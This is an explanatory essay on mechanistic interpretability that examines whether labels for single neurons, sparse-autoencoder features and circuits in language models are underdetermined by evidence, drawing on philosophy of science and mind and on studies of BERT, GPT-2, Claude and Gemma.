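# Whether the Meaning of a Neural Network's Parts Is Fixed by Single Units or by Circuits

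## Neurons, learned features, circuits and how they are labelled

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a neural network are active on which inputs and what each part contributes to the output. Researchers in this field routinely label a small component of a language model by finding the text on which it is active and writing a short description. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) reprints one such label, "terms related to sports injuries and their consequences", for a component of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. Researchers also explain whole behaviours by tracing groups of connected components, which they call circuits. A component may seem to have one meaning when they examine it alone and another when they examine its connections.

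*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a component that is active on words such as "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". It also reports a real component of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, which is active on text about tourism and pushes the output towards Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. The cat component could be labelled "cats", after the text that activates it, or "affection", after its effect on the output. Either would be a *unit-level attribution*, which is a single label that names no other component and should predict the component's behaviour wherever it is active. A *circuit-level attribution* would instead describe the component as a step from cats to affectionate words, whose meaning cannot be stated without saying what comes before and after it.

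To amplify a component, the experimenter fixes its activation (the number that measures how strongly it responds) at a chosen value while the rest of the model runs as usual. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) does this at every token (a word or piece of a word), while Liu and colleagues by default do so only at the token where the component was most active.

### Neurons and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to this running vector, known as the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the standard MLP as

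Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of σ(W₁h + b₁). One row of W₁ determines which inputs activate it. One column of W₂ determines what it adds to the residual stream when it is active. Even a single neuron therefore has two sides, and the architecture does not force them to concern the same topic.

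These coordinates are worth looking at in particular because the function σ acts on each of them separately, so the axes affect the computation. No such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so in principle one could rotate them without changing what the network computes.

A neuron would be easy to label if it were strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and if altering it shifted the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are not like this. Barez and colleagues call a neuron *polysemantic* if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour for both. The second condition excludes a neuron that is active on some text but has no effect there. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that early work on single neurons was inspired by the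 "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, and that neuroscientists have since found mixed responses in biological neurons too.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents many more features (here, any properties of the input) than its activation vector has dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In a toy case, three features, A, B and C, share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only A is present, with strength 1, the vector's component is 1 along A and −0.5 along B and C, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the right answer. If A and B are present together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works as long as few features are active at a time. But the first coordinate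 changes with all three features, so a researcher who inspects it as a neuron will find it responding to three unrelated things.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues stress that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemanticity arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or only useful.

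### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, there should be better things to label than neurons, namely the feature directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give its two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

a(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a(x) + b_dec

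The vector x is the model's activation at some chosen place, often the residual stream after a given layer. The encoder turns it into a much longer vector a(x), most of whose entries are zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. An SAE feature is one of those columns, taken with the activation that the encoder assigns to it. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

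‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₁

The squared term penalises reconstruction error. The other term, the sum of the absolute activations multiplied by a constant λ, encourages the autoencoder to activate few features. It stands in for a direct count of active features, which gradient descent cannot minimise because a count has zero slope almost everywhere. Because the sum also penalises strong activations, features tend to activate more weakly than they should. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder columns to compensate, so researchers fix each column's length at 1. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

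Neither term refers to human concepts or to what the rest of the model does with x. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore hold that SAE training supports the modest claim that the features form a sparse basis which reconstructs the training data well. Training does not establish that the features match a unique set of concepts, and a second run can produce a different dictionary.

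Like neurons, SAE features have an input side and an output side, which are the encoder and the decoder. *Steering LLMs?* treats the encoder as a set of unlabelled detectors. It doubts that the encoder weights represent a feature cleanly, since a detector may also depend on things other than the signal of interest, and it treats the decoder direction as the feature itself. Below, "unit" means a neuron or an SAE feature, whichever a researcher has chosen to label.

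### From activating text to a label

Researchers commonly start by running the model over a corpus, recording the unit's activation at every token, and keeping the passages where the activation is highest. The public site Neuronpedia already stores such passages for SAE features of several open models. A full scan is wasteful when only a few units are of interest, so Liu and colleagues instead insert words from the model's vocabulary into a short template and see which ones activate the unit.

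Next, someone writes down what the passages have in common. People did this by hand at first. For image networks, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) automated it by searching for the phrase with the highest pointwise mutual information with the image regions where a neuron is active. This measures how much more probable a phrase is given those regions than in general, so a description that would suit almost any picture scores badly. For language models, another language model now usually writes the description.

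The resulting label is a guess that needs a score. In the standard test, a person or model given only the label predicts the unit's activation on text that was not used to write the label, and the researcher compares the predictions with the recorded values. Liu and colleagues use a stricter version. A language model writes prompts that should activate the unit if the label is right, and near-miss prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates. Suppose the label is "cats", and 9 of 10 prompts about cats activate the unit, but only 4 of 10 prompts about dogs and lions leave it inactive. The score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.55, while a plain average would be 0.65. Their system requires both rates to be at least 0.8, so it would reject this label, then revise and retest it for up to ten rounds.

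Researchers can also label a unit by its effects, by changing its activation and listing the tokens whose probability rises or falls. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model both the inputs that activate a neuron and the output words associated with it. The model is told to describe, in a sentence or two, what activates the neuron and what the neuron does once active. It may connect the two if they are related, and otherwise should state each separately.

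Joshi and colleagues explain that a good score on held-out text is useful because it shows that the label separates contexts that activate the unit from contexts that do not, but that an intervention is needed to find out whether the model uses the unit for anything related to the label. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often presented hypotheses of this sort as conclusions.

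### Circuits and interventions

One can draw a network's computation on an input as a graph, with components as nodes and an arrow wherever one component's output feeds into another. A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and arrows that together are said to produce a particular behaviour. The nodes may be whole attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes.

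The best-known small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. In a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs, a head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also carries information about B. A head in the second layer, called the induction head, relies on this copied information to find that position when processing the latest B, and then raises the probability of C.

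Evidence for a circuit comes from replacing activations and watching the output. The methods differ in the replacement value:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. It is simple, but zero may be a value that the unit rarely or never takes, in which case later layers receive input unlike anything they met in training.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average over a dataset. This removes what is specific to the current input and keeps the usual level.
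- *Resampling* uses the activation that the unit takes on a different input. In a version called causal scrubbing, researchers draw that input from those which their hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should survive the swap.
- *Patching* uses the activation from one source input, picked for a specific contrast.

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If a researcher copies one component's activation from the Italian prompt into the French run and the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The test cannot detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Path patching, a finer variant, replaces the value along a single arrow of the graph and leaves the component's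 other connections unchanged.

To judge a circuit as a whole, Arora and colleagues use two ratios. Their test case is agreement between subject and verb in the model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the metric m is the model's raw score for "are" minus its score for "is", averaged over many such prompts. Write m(M) for the intact model, m(C) for a run with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, m(M∖C) for a run with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) for a run with every node ablated. Then

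faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Suppose the intact model scores 4.0 and the fully ablated one 0.5. The circuit alone scores 3.3, so its faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. With the circuit ablated and the rest intact, the model still scores 1.2, which gives a completeness of 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so the second number, despite its name, should be low. (Barez and colleagues use "completeness" the other way round, for the share of the behaviour that a circuit explains.)

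The two ratios need not add up to 1. If a network has two independent copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit containing one copy has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because the other copy still produces the behaviour when the first is removed. Faithfulness alone would not reveal the duplicate. Arora and colleagues get nearly perfect results on both measures with about 200 neurons, but on short sentences built from templates. According to Barez and colleagues, the typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

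### Joining units to circuits

Researchers may label the units before or after they trace the connections between them. Circuit Tracer, a tool that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, starts with labelled units. It replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and imitate what the MLPs compute. For a single prompt, it then calculates how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one. The features have machine-written labels, so a reader can follow the finished graph almost like a chain of reasoning. The cat component would appear in this graph as a box marked "cats", with an arrow towards "cute". If the label were wrong, the explanation would be wrong at that point even if the arrow were accurate.

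Other researchers begin with a behaviour, which they define by a set of prompts, and look for the circuit before naming its parts. The method ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting it if the patch changes the metric by less than a set threshold. The researchers then study what the remaining parts do. "Induction head" is this kind of name. It describes a job inside a circuit and makes little sense without the earlier head whose output it uses. The name also depends on the prompts used to define the behaviour. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, as Sharkey and colleagues note, so a head with a clear job in one circuit may have a different job in another.

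## What it means for a meaning to be underdetermined

The evidence for any label or circuit comes from a limited set of texts and interventions, and several incompatible descriptions may fit all of it. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 texts through a language model and finds that one unit is active on 30 of them. Those 30 are in French and contain accented letters, while the other 970 are in English and contain none. The labels "French" and "accented letters" both predict the unit's activity correctly on all 1,000 texts. Another 10,000 texts of these two kinds would not help the researcher choose between the two labels.

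Let E be the evidence so far, a list of cases that each include an input, any intervention the researcher made, and the activation or output that followed. A *reading* is a candidate meaning for a unit or a circuit, and it fits E if it correctly predicts the activation or output in every case. E *underdetermines* the meaning if two readings both fit E but give different predictions for some possible case outside it. Readings are seldom right every time, so in practice a reading usually counts as fitting if it scores above some threshold, or no worse than its rivals.

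For the French unit, the disputed cases are easy to construct. "Le chat dort sur le lit" is French without accents, and "El niño comió más" is Spanish with them. The two labels make opposite predictions about each sentence. Two compound labels also fit the first 1,000 texts, and they cover the remaining outcomes:

| Reading | Unaccented French | Accented Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| French | active | inactive |
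| Accented letters | inactive | active |
| French with accented letters | inactive | inactive |
| French or accented letters | active | active |

Every possible result rules out three of these readings, but readings that are not in the table may fit the result as well as the fourth does. If the unit is active on both sentences, "Romance languages" fits as well as "French or accented letters", and the researcher needs another test, such as Spanish without accents. The near-miss prompts of Liu and colleagues serve the same purpose if their writer thinks of the right alternative. Testing "French" against unaccented Dutch sentences reveals nothing about accents, because both of the original labels predict that the unit will be inactive.

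### Polysemantic units, vague labels and noise

The correct label for a polysemantic unit contains an "or", such as "French text or recipes". Thorough testing can establish this label, because no other reading fits the evidence. The French unit's meaning is underdetermined because more than one simple label fits the evidence. Both problems can occur together, when the tests so far do not show whether a unit responds to one topic or two.

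A label is vague when its words have unclear boundaries. An English menu that lists coq au vin is French to some degree, and two people who agree about everything the unit does may disagree about whether the menu counts as French. They could resolve this by stipulating, for example, that a text is French if more than half its words are, but that would not settle whether the unit tracks the language or the accents.

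Underdetermination also differs from noise. A model with fixed weights gives the same activation each time it processes the same text, apart from rounding, so noise comes mainly from the choice of texts and from errors in judging the label. If one label scores 0.91 and another 0.89, a second sample might reverse the order, and a larger sample will show whether the gap is real. Settling the French unit's meaning requires a different kind of text rather than a larger sample of the same kind.

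Two descriptions may differ only in their level of detail. "Active on French" and a full list of the weights that make the unit active on French do not disagree about any case. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biological neuron. A scientist can treat its firing as a single step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and both accounts are mechanistic. "Active on French" and "active on Romance languages" are rival descriptions, not one description at two levels of detail, because they disagree about whether the unit is active on Spanish.

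### Rival theories and failed predictions

Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* divides it into two kinds. *Contrastive* underdetermination occurs when one body of evidence supports more than one theory, as with the French unit. *Holist* underdetermination occurs when a prediction fails and it is unclear which assumption to give up.

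Holist underdetermination goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that a hypothesis makes predictions only together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but an experiment by Foucault indicated the reverse. Duhem thought this showed a mistake somewhere in the group of assumptions, but not that the particle hypothesis was the mistake. Astronomers faced a similar choice when Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. They kept the mechanics, supposed that there was an eighth planet, and found Neptune in 1846. They also supposed that a planet called Vulcan explained the errors in Mercury's predicted orbit, but Vulcan does not exist.

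The evidence can also leave a unit's label underdetermined. Suppose a unit labeled "French" is inactive on "Le chat dort sur le lit". The label may be wrong, but the sentence may also be too short to activate the unit, or the researcher may have set the threshold for "active" too high. If the unit is an SAE feature, the autoencoder may have reconstructed this sentence badly.

How serious contrastive underdetermination is depends on which rival hypotheses count. The hypothesis that the unit means "French until this experiment ends, and Korean afterwards" fits all the data, and philosophers have proposed methods for constructing such a rival to any theory. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, replies that these rivals only repeat Descartes' worry about an all-powerful deceiver, which threatens every belief equally and poses no special problem for science. Stanford (2023) explains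 in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that the challenge was supposed to come from rival accounts of the hidden workings behind the phenomena. By that standard, a list of the unit's recorded activations is not a rival to "French", although it fits the data perfectly.

Philip Kitcher and others conclude that scientists should keep their theory until someone produces a serious alternative. Stanford thinks this is too complacent. He argues that in each period of mechanics from Aristotle to the present, the evidence already supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived, and he expects the same to be true now. Labels are short and easy to test, so interpretability researchers can search for rivals more deliberately than Newton's contemporaries could, but they can compare only the labels that people or models have produced.

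### Missing evidence and missing facts

Underdetermination may be temporary. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, point out that new instruments and background knowledge can help researchers distinguish theories that once made identical predictions. Likewise, two readings of a unit may predict the same activation on every input but different effects when a researcher ablates it. In such cases there is a right answer, but the researcher lacks the evidence for it. W. V. O. Quine argued that, by contrast, there is no right answer about what words mean.

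The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out Quine's argument. A linguist meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. When a rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess, then tests it by saying "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting when the speaker agrees. The speaker agrees when there is a rabbit and disagrees when there is an owl. Quine calls the set of stimulations that prompt agreement or disagreement the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, and here "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Lo, a rabbit". But a second linguist has guessed "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". An undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so every answer fits both translations.

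A linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Quine argues that a yes would not show that "gavagai" means the whole rabbit, because the linguist must first translate "is the same as". If the native phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the second linguist would also expect a yes. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that some adjusted translation will always survive, even if an odd one.

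None of this yet shows that the question has no answer. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, and nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that even if everyone accepted one complete theory of the physical world, rival translations would still fit all the physical facts. He was also a physicalist, who held that if the physical facts do not settle a question, there is "no fact of the matter". The conclusion that the question has no answer therefore needs two premises, that rival translations fit all the physical facts and that no other facts could decide between them.

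Both premises are open to challenge, and some philosophers reject the conclusion because it implies that speakers do not determinately know what they mean. That objection does not apply to neurons. Other philosophers accept a milder version of the conclusion. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, for example, treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and suggests that the degree is probably not very high.

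The two labels for the French unit are far from Quine's case, because testing the unit on one sentence can distinguish them. A closer parallel would be two readings that predict the same result for every input and intervention but assign the unit different meanings. Even then, someone might hold that a further fact, such as how training produced the unit, determines which reading is correct.

### Carrier, content and algorithm

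People who disagree about a unit's meaning may be answering different questions. They may disagree about which item carries the meaning, such as one neuron or a direction to which many neurons contribute. They may agree on the item but disagree about its content, such as whether it represents French or accents. They may also disagree about the algorithm the item serves. A model that continues French text in French might use the unit as a flag that makes all French words more likely. Or it might have no such flag, and each recent word might make the words that usually follow it more likely, with the unit as one small contribution among many.

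Philosophers call whatever carries a content its *vehicle*. Williams and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content, so it can refer to a direction in activation space or to the Golden Gate Bridge. The confusion matters here because evidence can identify one without identifying the other. For example, a researcher may know exactly which neuron is active but not whether it detects French.

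The standard philosophical puzzle about content concerns a frog that feeds itself by snapping at small, dark, moving things. The signal in its visual system could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". One simple theory is that a signal means whatever causes it, but this makes error impossible, because anything that set off the signal by mistake would become part of its meaning. The theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) appeal instead to the signal's function, which most of them explain by natural selection. Fodor objected that function doesn't settle the meaning either. If the flies around the frog's ancestors were all small, dark, moving things, and the small, dark, moving things were all flies, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other.

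Fred Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, but he saw that functions can be ambiguous. Some ocean bacteria contain magnets that steer them down into sediment with little oxygen, and the magnets' function could be described as indicating either magnetic north or the absence of oxygen. In 1986 he therefore required, for determinate content, that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing, because then no fixed list of nearer causes, such as magnetic north, could be the content instead. By this test, the signal of a frog with a single inborn way of detecting prey would have no determinate content. Dretske later appears to have dropped this as a general requirement.

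Ruth Millikan derives the signal's meaning from the system that uses it. The tongue-darting mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it could do only when the signal coincided with food, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander starts instead from the system that produces the signal. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value, because the frog's eye and brain never had one, so on her account the signal means roughly "small, dark, moving thing".

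If the frog snaps at something small, dark and moving that is not edible, Millikan would say the signal was mistaken and Neander would say it was correct. They can agree about everything the frog will do, so watching more frogs will not settle the dispute. Their answers resemble the labels "affection" and "cats" for the hypothetical cat component. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing. The philosopher Bergman accepts that the frog's signal has no fully determinate content, and compares this to ordinary vagueness.

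Experiments can still rule out some candidate meanings. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace imagines cells in a toad's retina that respond to flies but not to small moving black dots, which would support "fly" over "black dot". But Mace is mainly concerned with how neuroscientists identify the vehicle, the signal that carries the meaning. When a neuron fires more often in response to a stimulus, the vehicle might be each electrical spike, the whole sequence of spikes, or the rate of firing compared with its usual level.

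Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, finds the same difficulty in the search for memory traces. The candidates include molecules, synapses and groups of neurons, and anyone who chooses groups must still decide which neurons belong to one. Researchers cope by ignoring detail. For example, they may define a group by the percentage of active neurons in a region. This makes the pattern easier to find again in another brain, but it does not rule out synapses as the memory trace. Mace thinks these are gaps in knowledge, unlike Quine's cases, where there is no fact to know, but that they are unusually hard to close. Scientists normally confirm that something is real by detecting it with several methods, which requires already knowing what would count as detecting the same thing. Mace also notes that an experimenter cannot keep the rest of a brain unchanged while changing one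 part. That obstacle is much smaller in an artificial network, where researchers can alter a single activation, but they still have to choose between a neuron and a direction.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) give an exact definition for algorithms in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They treat an explanation as a *computational abstraction*, a pair (S, τ) in which S is a circuit and τ maps the circuit's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. For example, τ might map any activation of a certain neuron above 0.5 to "the text is French", and any lower value to "the text is not French". Two explanations are *incompatible* if they have the same explanatory goal and the same strategy for simplifying the network, but posit different computational abstractions. They may propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of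 the network. Explanations of different behaviours, or at different levels of abstraction, do not count as incompatible, because they differ in goal or strategy. A method is *identifiable* if its standards can accept only one explanation. The methods that Méloux and colleagues tried on very small networks were not identifiable.

Two algorithms that give the same output on every input can still differ in a possible case if the cases include interventions. If the model has a language flag, ablating it should disturb French text of every kind, whereas if each word only makes the words that usually follow it more likely, ablating one unit should do limited damage. The part of the definition about location is more debatable, because if a network has duplicate mechanisms, two accurate explanations that each describe one copy count as incompatible. They contradict each other only if at least one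 also includes the claim that the algorithm runs nowhere else.

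## Labels drawn from the inputs that activate a unit

The text that activates a unit does not always determine its label, so collecting more of that text may not be enough to label the unit. The French unit was a hypothetical example, but the same problem occurs in real models with ordinary English text.

### One BERT neuron, three labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. Its last layer represents a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, which they call neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets (one of Quora questions, two of Wikipedia text and one of novels) through the model, then read the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron.

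On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described people taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher who had only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

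To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron or for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron sets and 14 per cent of the sets of randomly picked sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. But a neuron's pattern changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

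Random directions did as well as neurons, at 82 per cent. The "neurons" here are coordinates of a layer's output vector rather than units inside an MLP, so there is less reason to expect their axes to be special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, and share a topic that may have little to do with the direction. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

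Some directions carried over between collections. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This would happen by chance for 1.7 per cent of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9 per cent in all four. The 1.9 per cent is also far above chance, since the same coincidence would have to occur in all four collections, but most of the relationships found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

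One remedy is a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a mixture of many text collections, and studies only neurons that promote a particular next token, on the expectation that these behave more consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. A mixed corpus also doesn't help separate properties that occur together in all of its collections.

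### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated method for labelling all 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron from excerpts that strongly activated it, then used only the label to predict the neuron's activations on test excerpts. Each label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly, but that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

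Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of these high-scoring labels and read each as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and on nothing else. For one test, GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the other, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered it. They calculated

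precision = (covered cases where the neuron is active) / (all covered cases)

recall = (covered cases where the neuron is active) / (all cases where the neuron is active)

A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

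The labels had reached 0.8 or more on GPT-4's score because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test excerpts. They used ten for each neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about every "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the random excerpts would rarely reveal the mistake.

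Even on a fair sample of cases, a label that is too broad can get the same score as one that is too narrow. Suppose a unit is active on 100 test passages, all about violins or cellos. "Musical instruments" covers those 100 and another 100 on which the unit is inactive, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. "Violins" covers 50 passages, and the unit is active on all of them, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which Huang and colleagues use as their overall score, is 0.67 for both labels.

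The labels averaged 0.56 on this score, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Among the 300 labels, the score had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, but all 300 had scored at least 0.8 on GPT-4's measure, so a correlation would be hard to detect. The test also counts any activation above zero as active, so a label that describes only the strong activations loses recall. This strict threshold is appropriate for a claim about what a single unit means, which is supposed to hold wherever the unit is active.

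Huang and colleagues also tested the labels by patching. If a neuron represents the year, patching in its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer to "The year after 2023 is" from 2024 to 2001. They patched groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times or places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels and scores changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, and only those with number labels changed it more often.

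Changing a single neuron never changed an answer on any task. This alone does not refute the labels, since a concept spread over hundreds of neurons may survive a change to one of them. The stronger evidence against the labels is that they mostly failed to identify the useful neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens had much larger effects than those chosen by label, and in the first layer the best 20 per cent of the correlated neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total effect.

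### Features, neurons and weak activations

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested the expectation that SAE features would be easier to label than neurons. They compared 100 random features from an autoencoder of about a million features with 100 random MLP neurons, all from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Claude 3 Opus labelled each unit and used the label to predict its activation on held-out text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron. For 82 per cent of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

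This is good evidence that the features are easier to describe than the neurons, but weaker evidence that any particular label is correct, because Templeton and colleagues did not ask how many other labels would have predicted the activations equally well.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* examined four features in detail, chosen for their straightforward interpretations. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activating passages for each feature matched its label, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that activated a feature strongly matched its label well, and those that activated it weakly matched less well. The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transport infrastructure was strongly active on trains, tunnels and even wormholes, and weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

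Templeton and colleagues suggest several causes. The activation may reflect the model's confidence, the autoencoder may have separated its features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations. They worry little about the weakest activations because the strongest ones have the most effect on the model. This is reasonable for predicting the model's behaviour but less helpful for deciding what the feature means, because the labels "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco landmarks, above all the bridge" differ mainly in the weaker activations they predict.

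The ratings also measure only how often the concept is present when the feature is active, which corresponds to recall in Huang and colleagues' terms. The label "San Francisco" could do well on that measure too, since it fits passages about the bridge. Ruling it out requires checking that the feature stays inactive on other text about the city. Templeton and colleagues report that this side of the fit was harder to measure rigorously, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without bias. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) finds that most human studies of neuron labels also check only whether the label matches the top-activating inputs.

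### Automated labelling in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods sample more widely. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model receives up to ten of the examples that activate a feature most strongly and five from each quarter of the feature's range of nonzero activations. Another model then tests the label on examples from across that range, on random text that doesn't activate the feature, and on harder cases in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. The harder cases matter because random text rarely shows whether a label is too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

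Closer tests have found many labels too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, and report that these refute labels more effectively. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to match that label did not activate the feature, but text about the programming language Dart and its Flutter package activated it strongly. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

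A single label also fails if the unit is polysemantic. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o describe the excerpts that most activate a neuron, split the descriptions into single conditions, and group the conditions by similarity. They then rewrite each group's label in up to five rounds, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activation. The neurons they studied in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 groups, depending on the layer, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged 2.2 to 2.5.

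Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10. The highest layer average was 0.66, which corresponds to about 44 per cent of the variance. The neurons were the 200 most frequently active in each layer, so they may not be typical.

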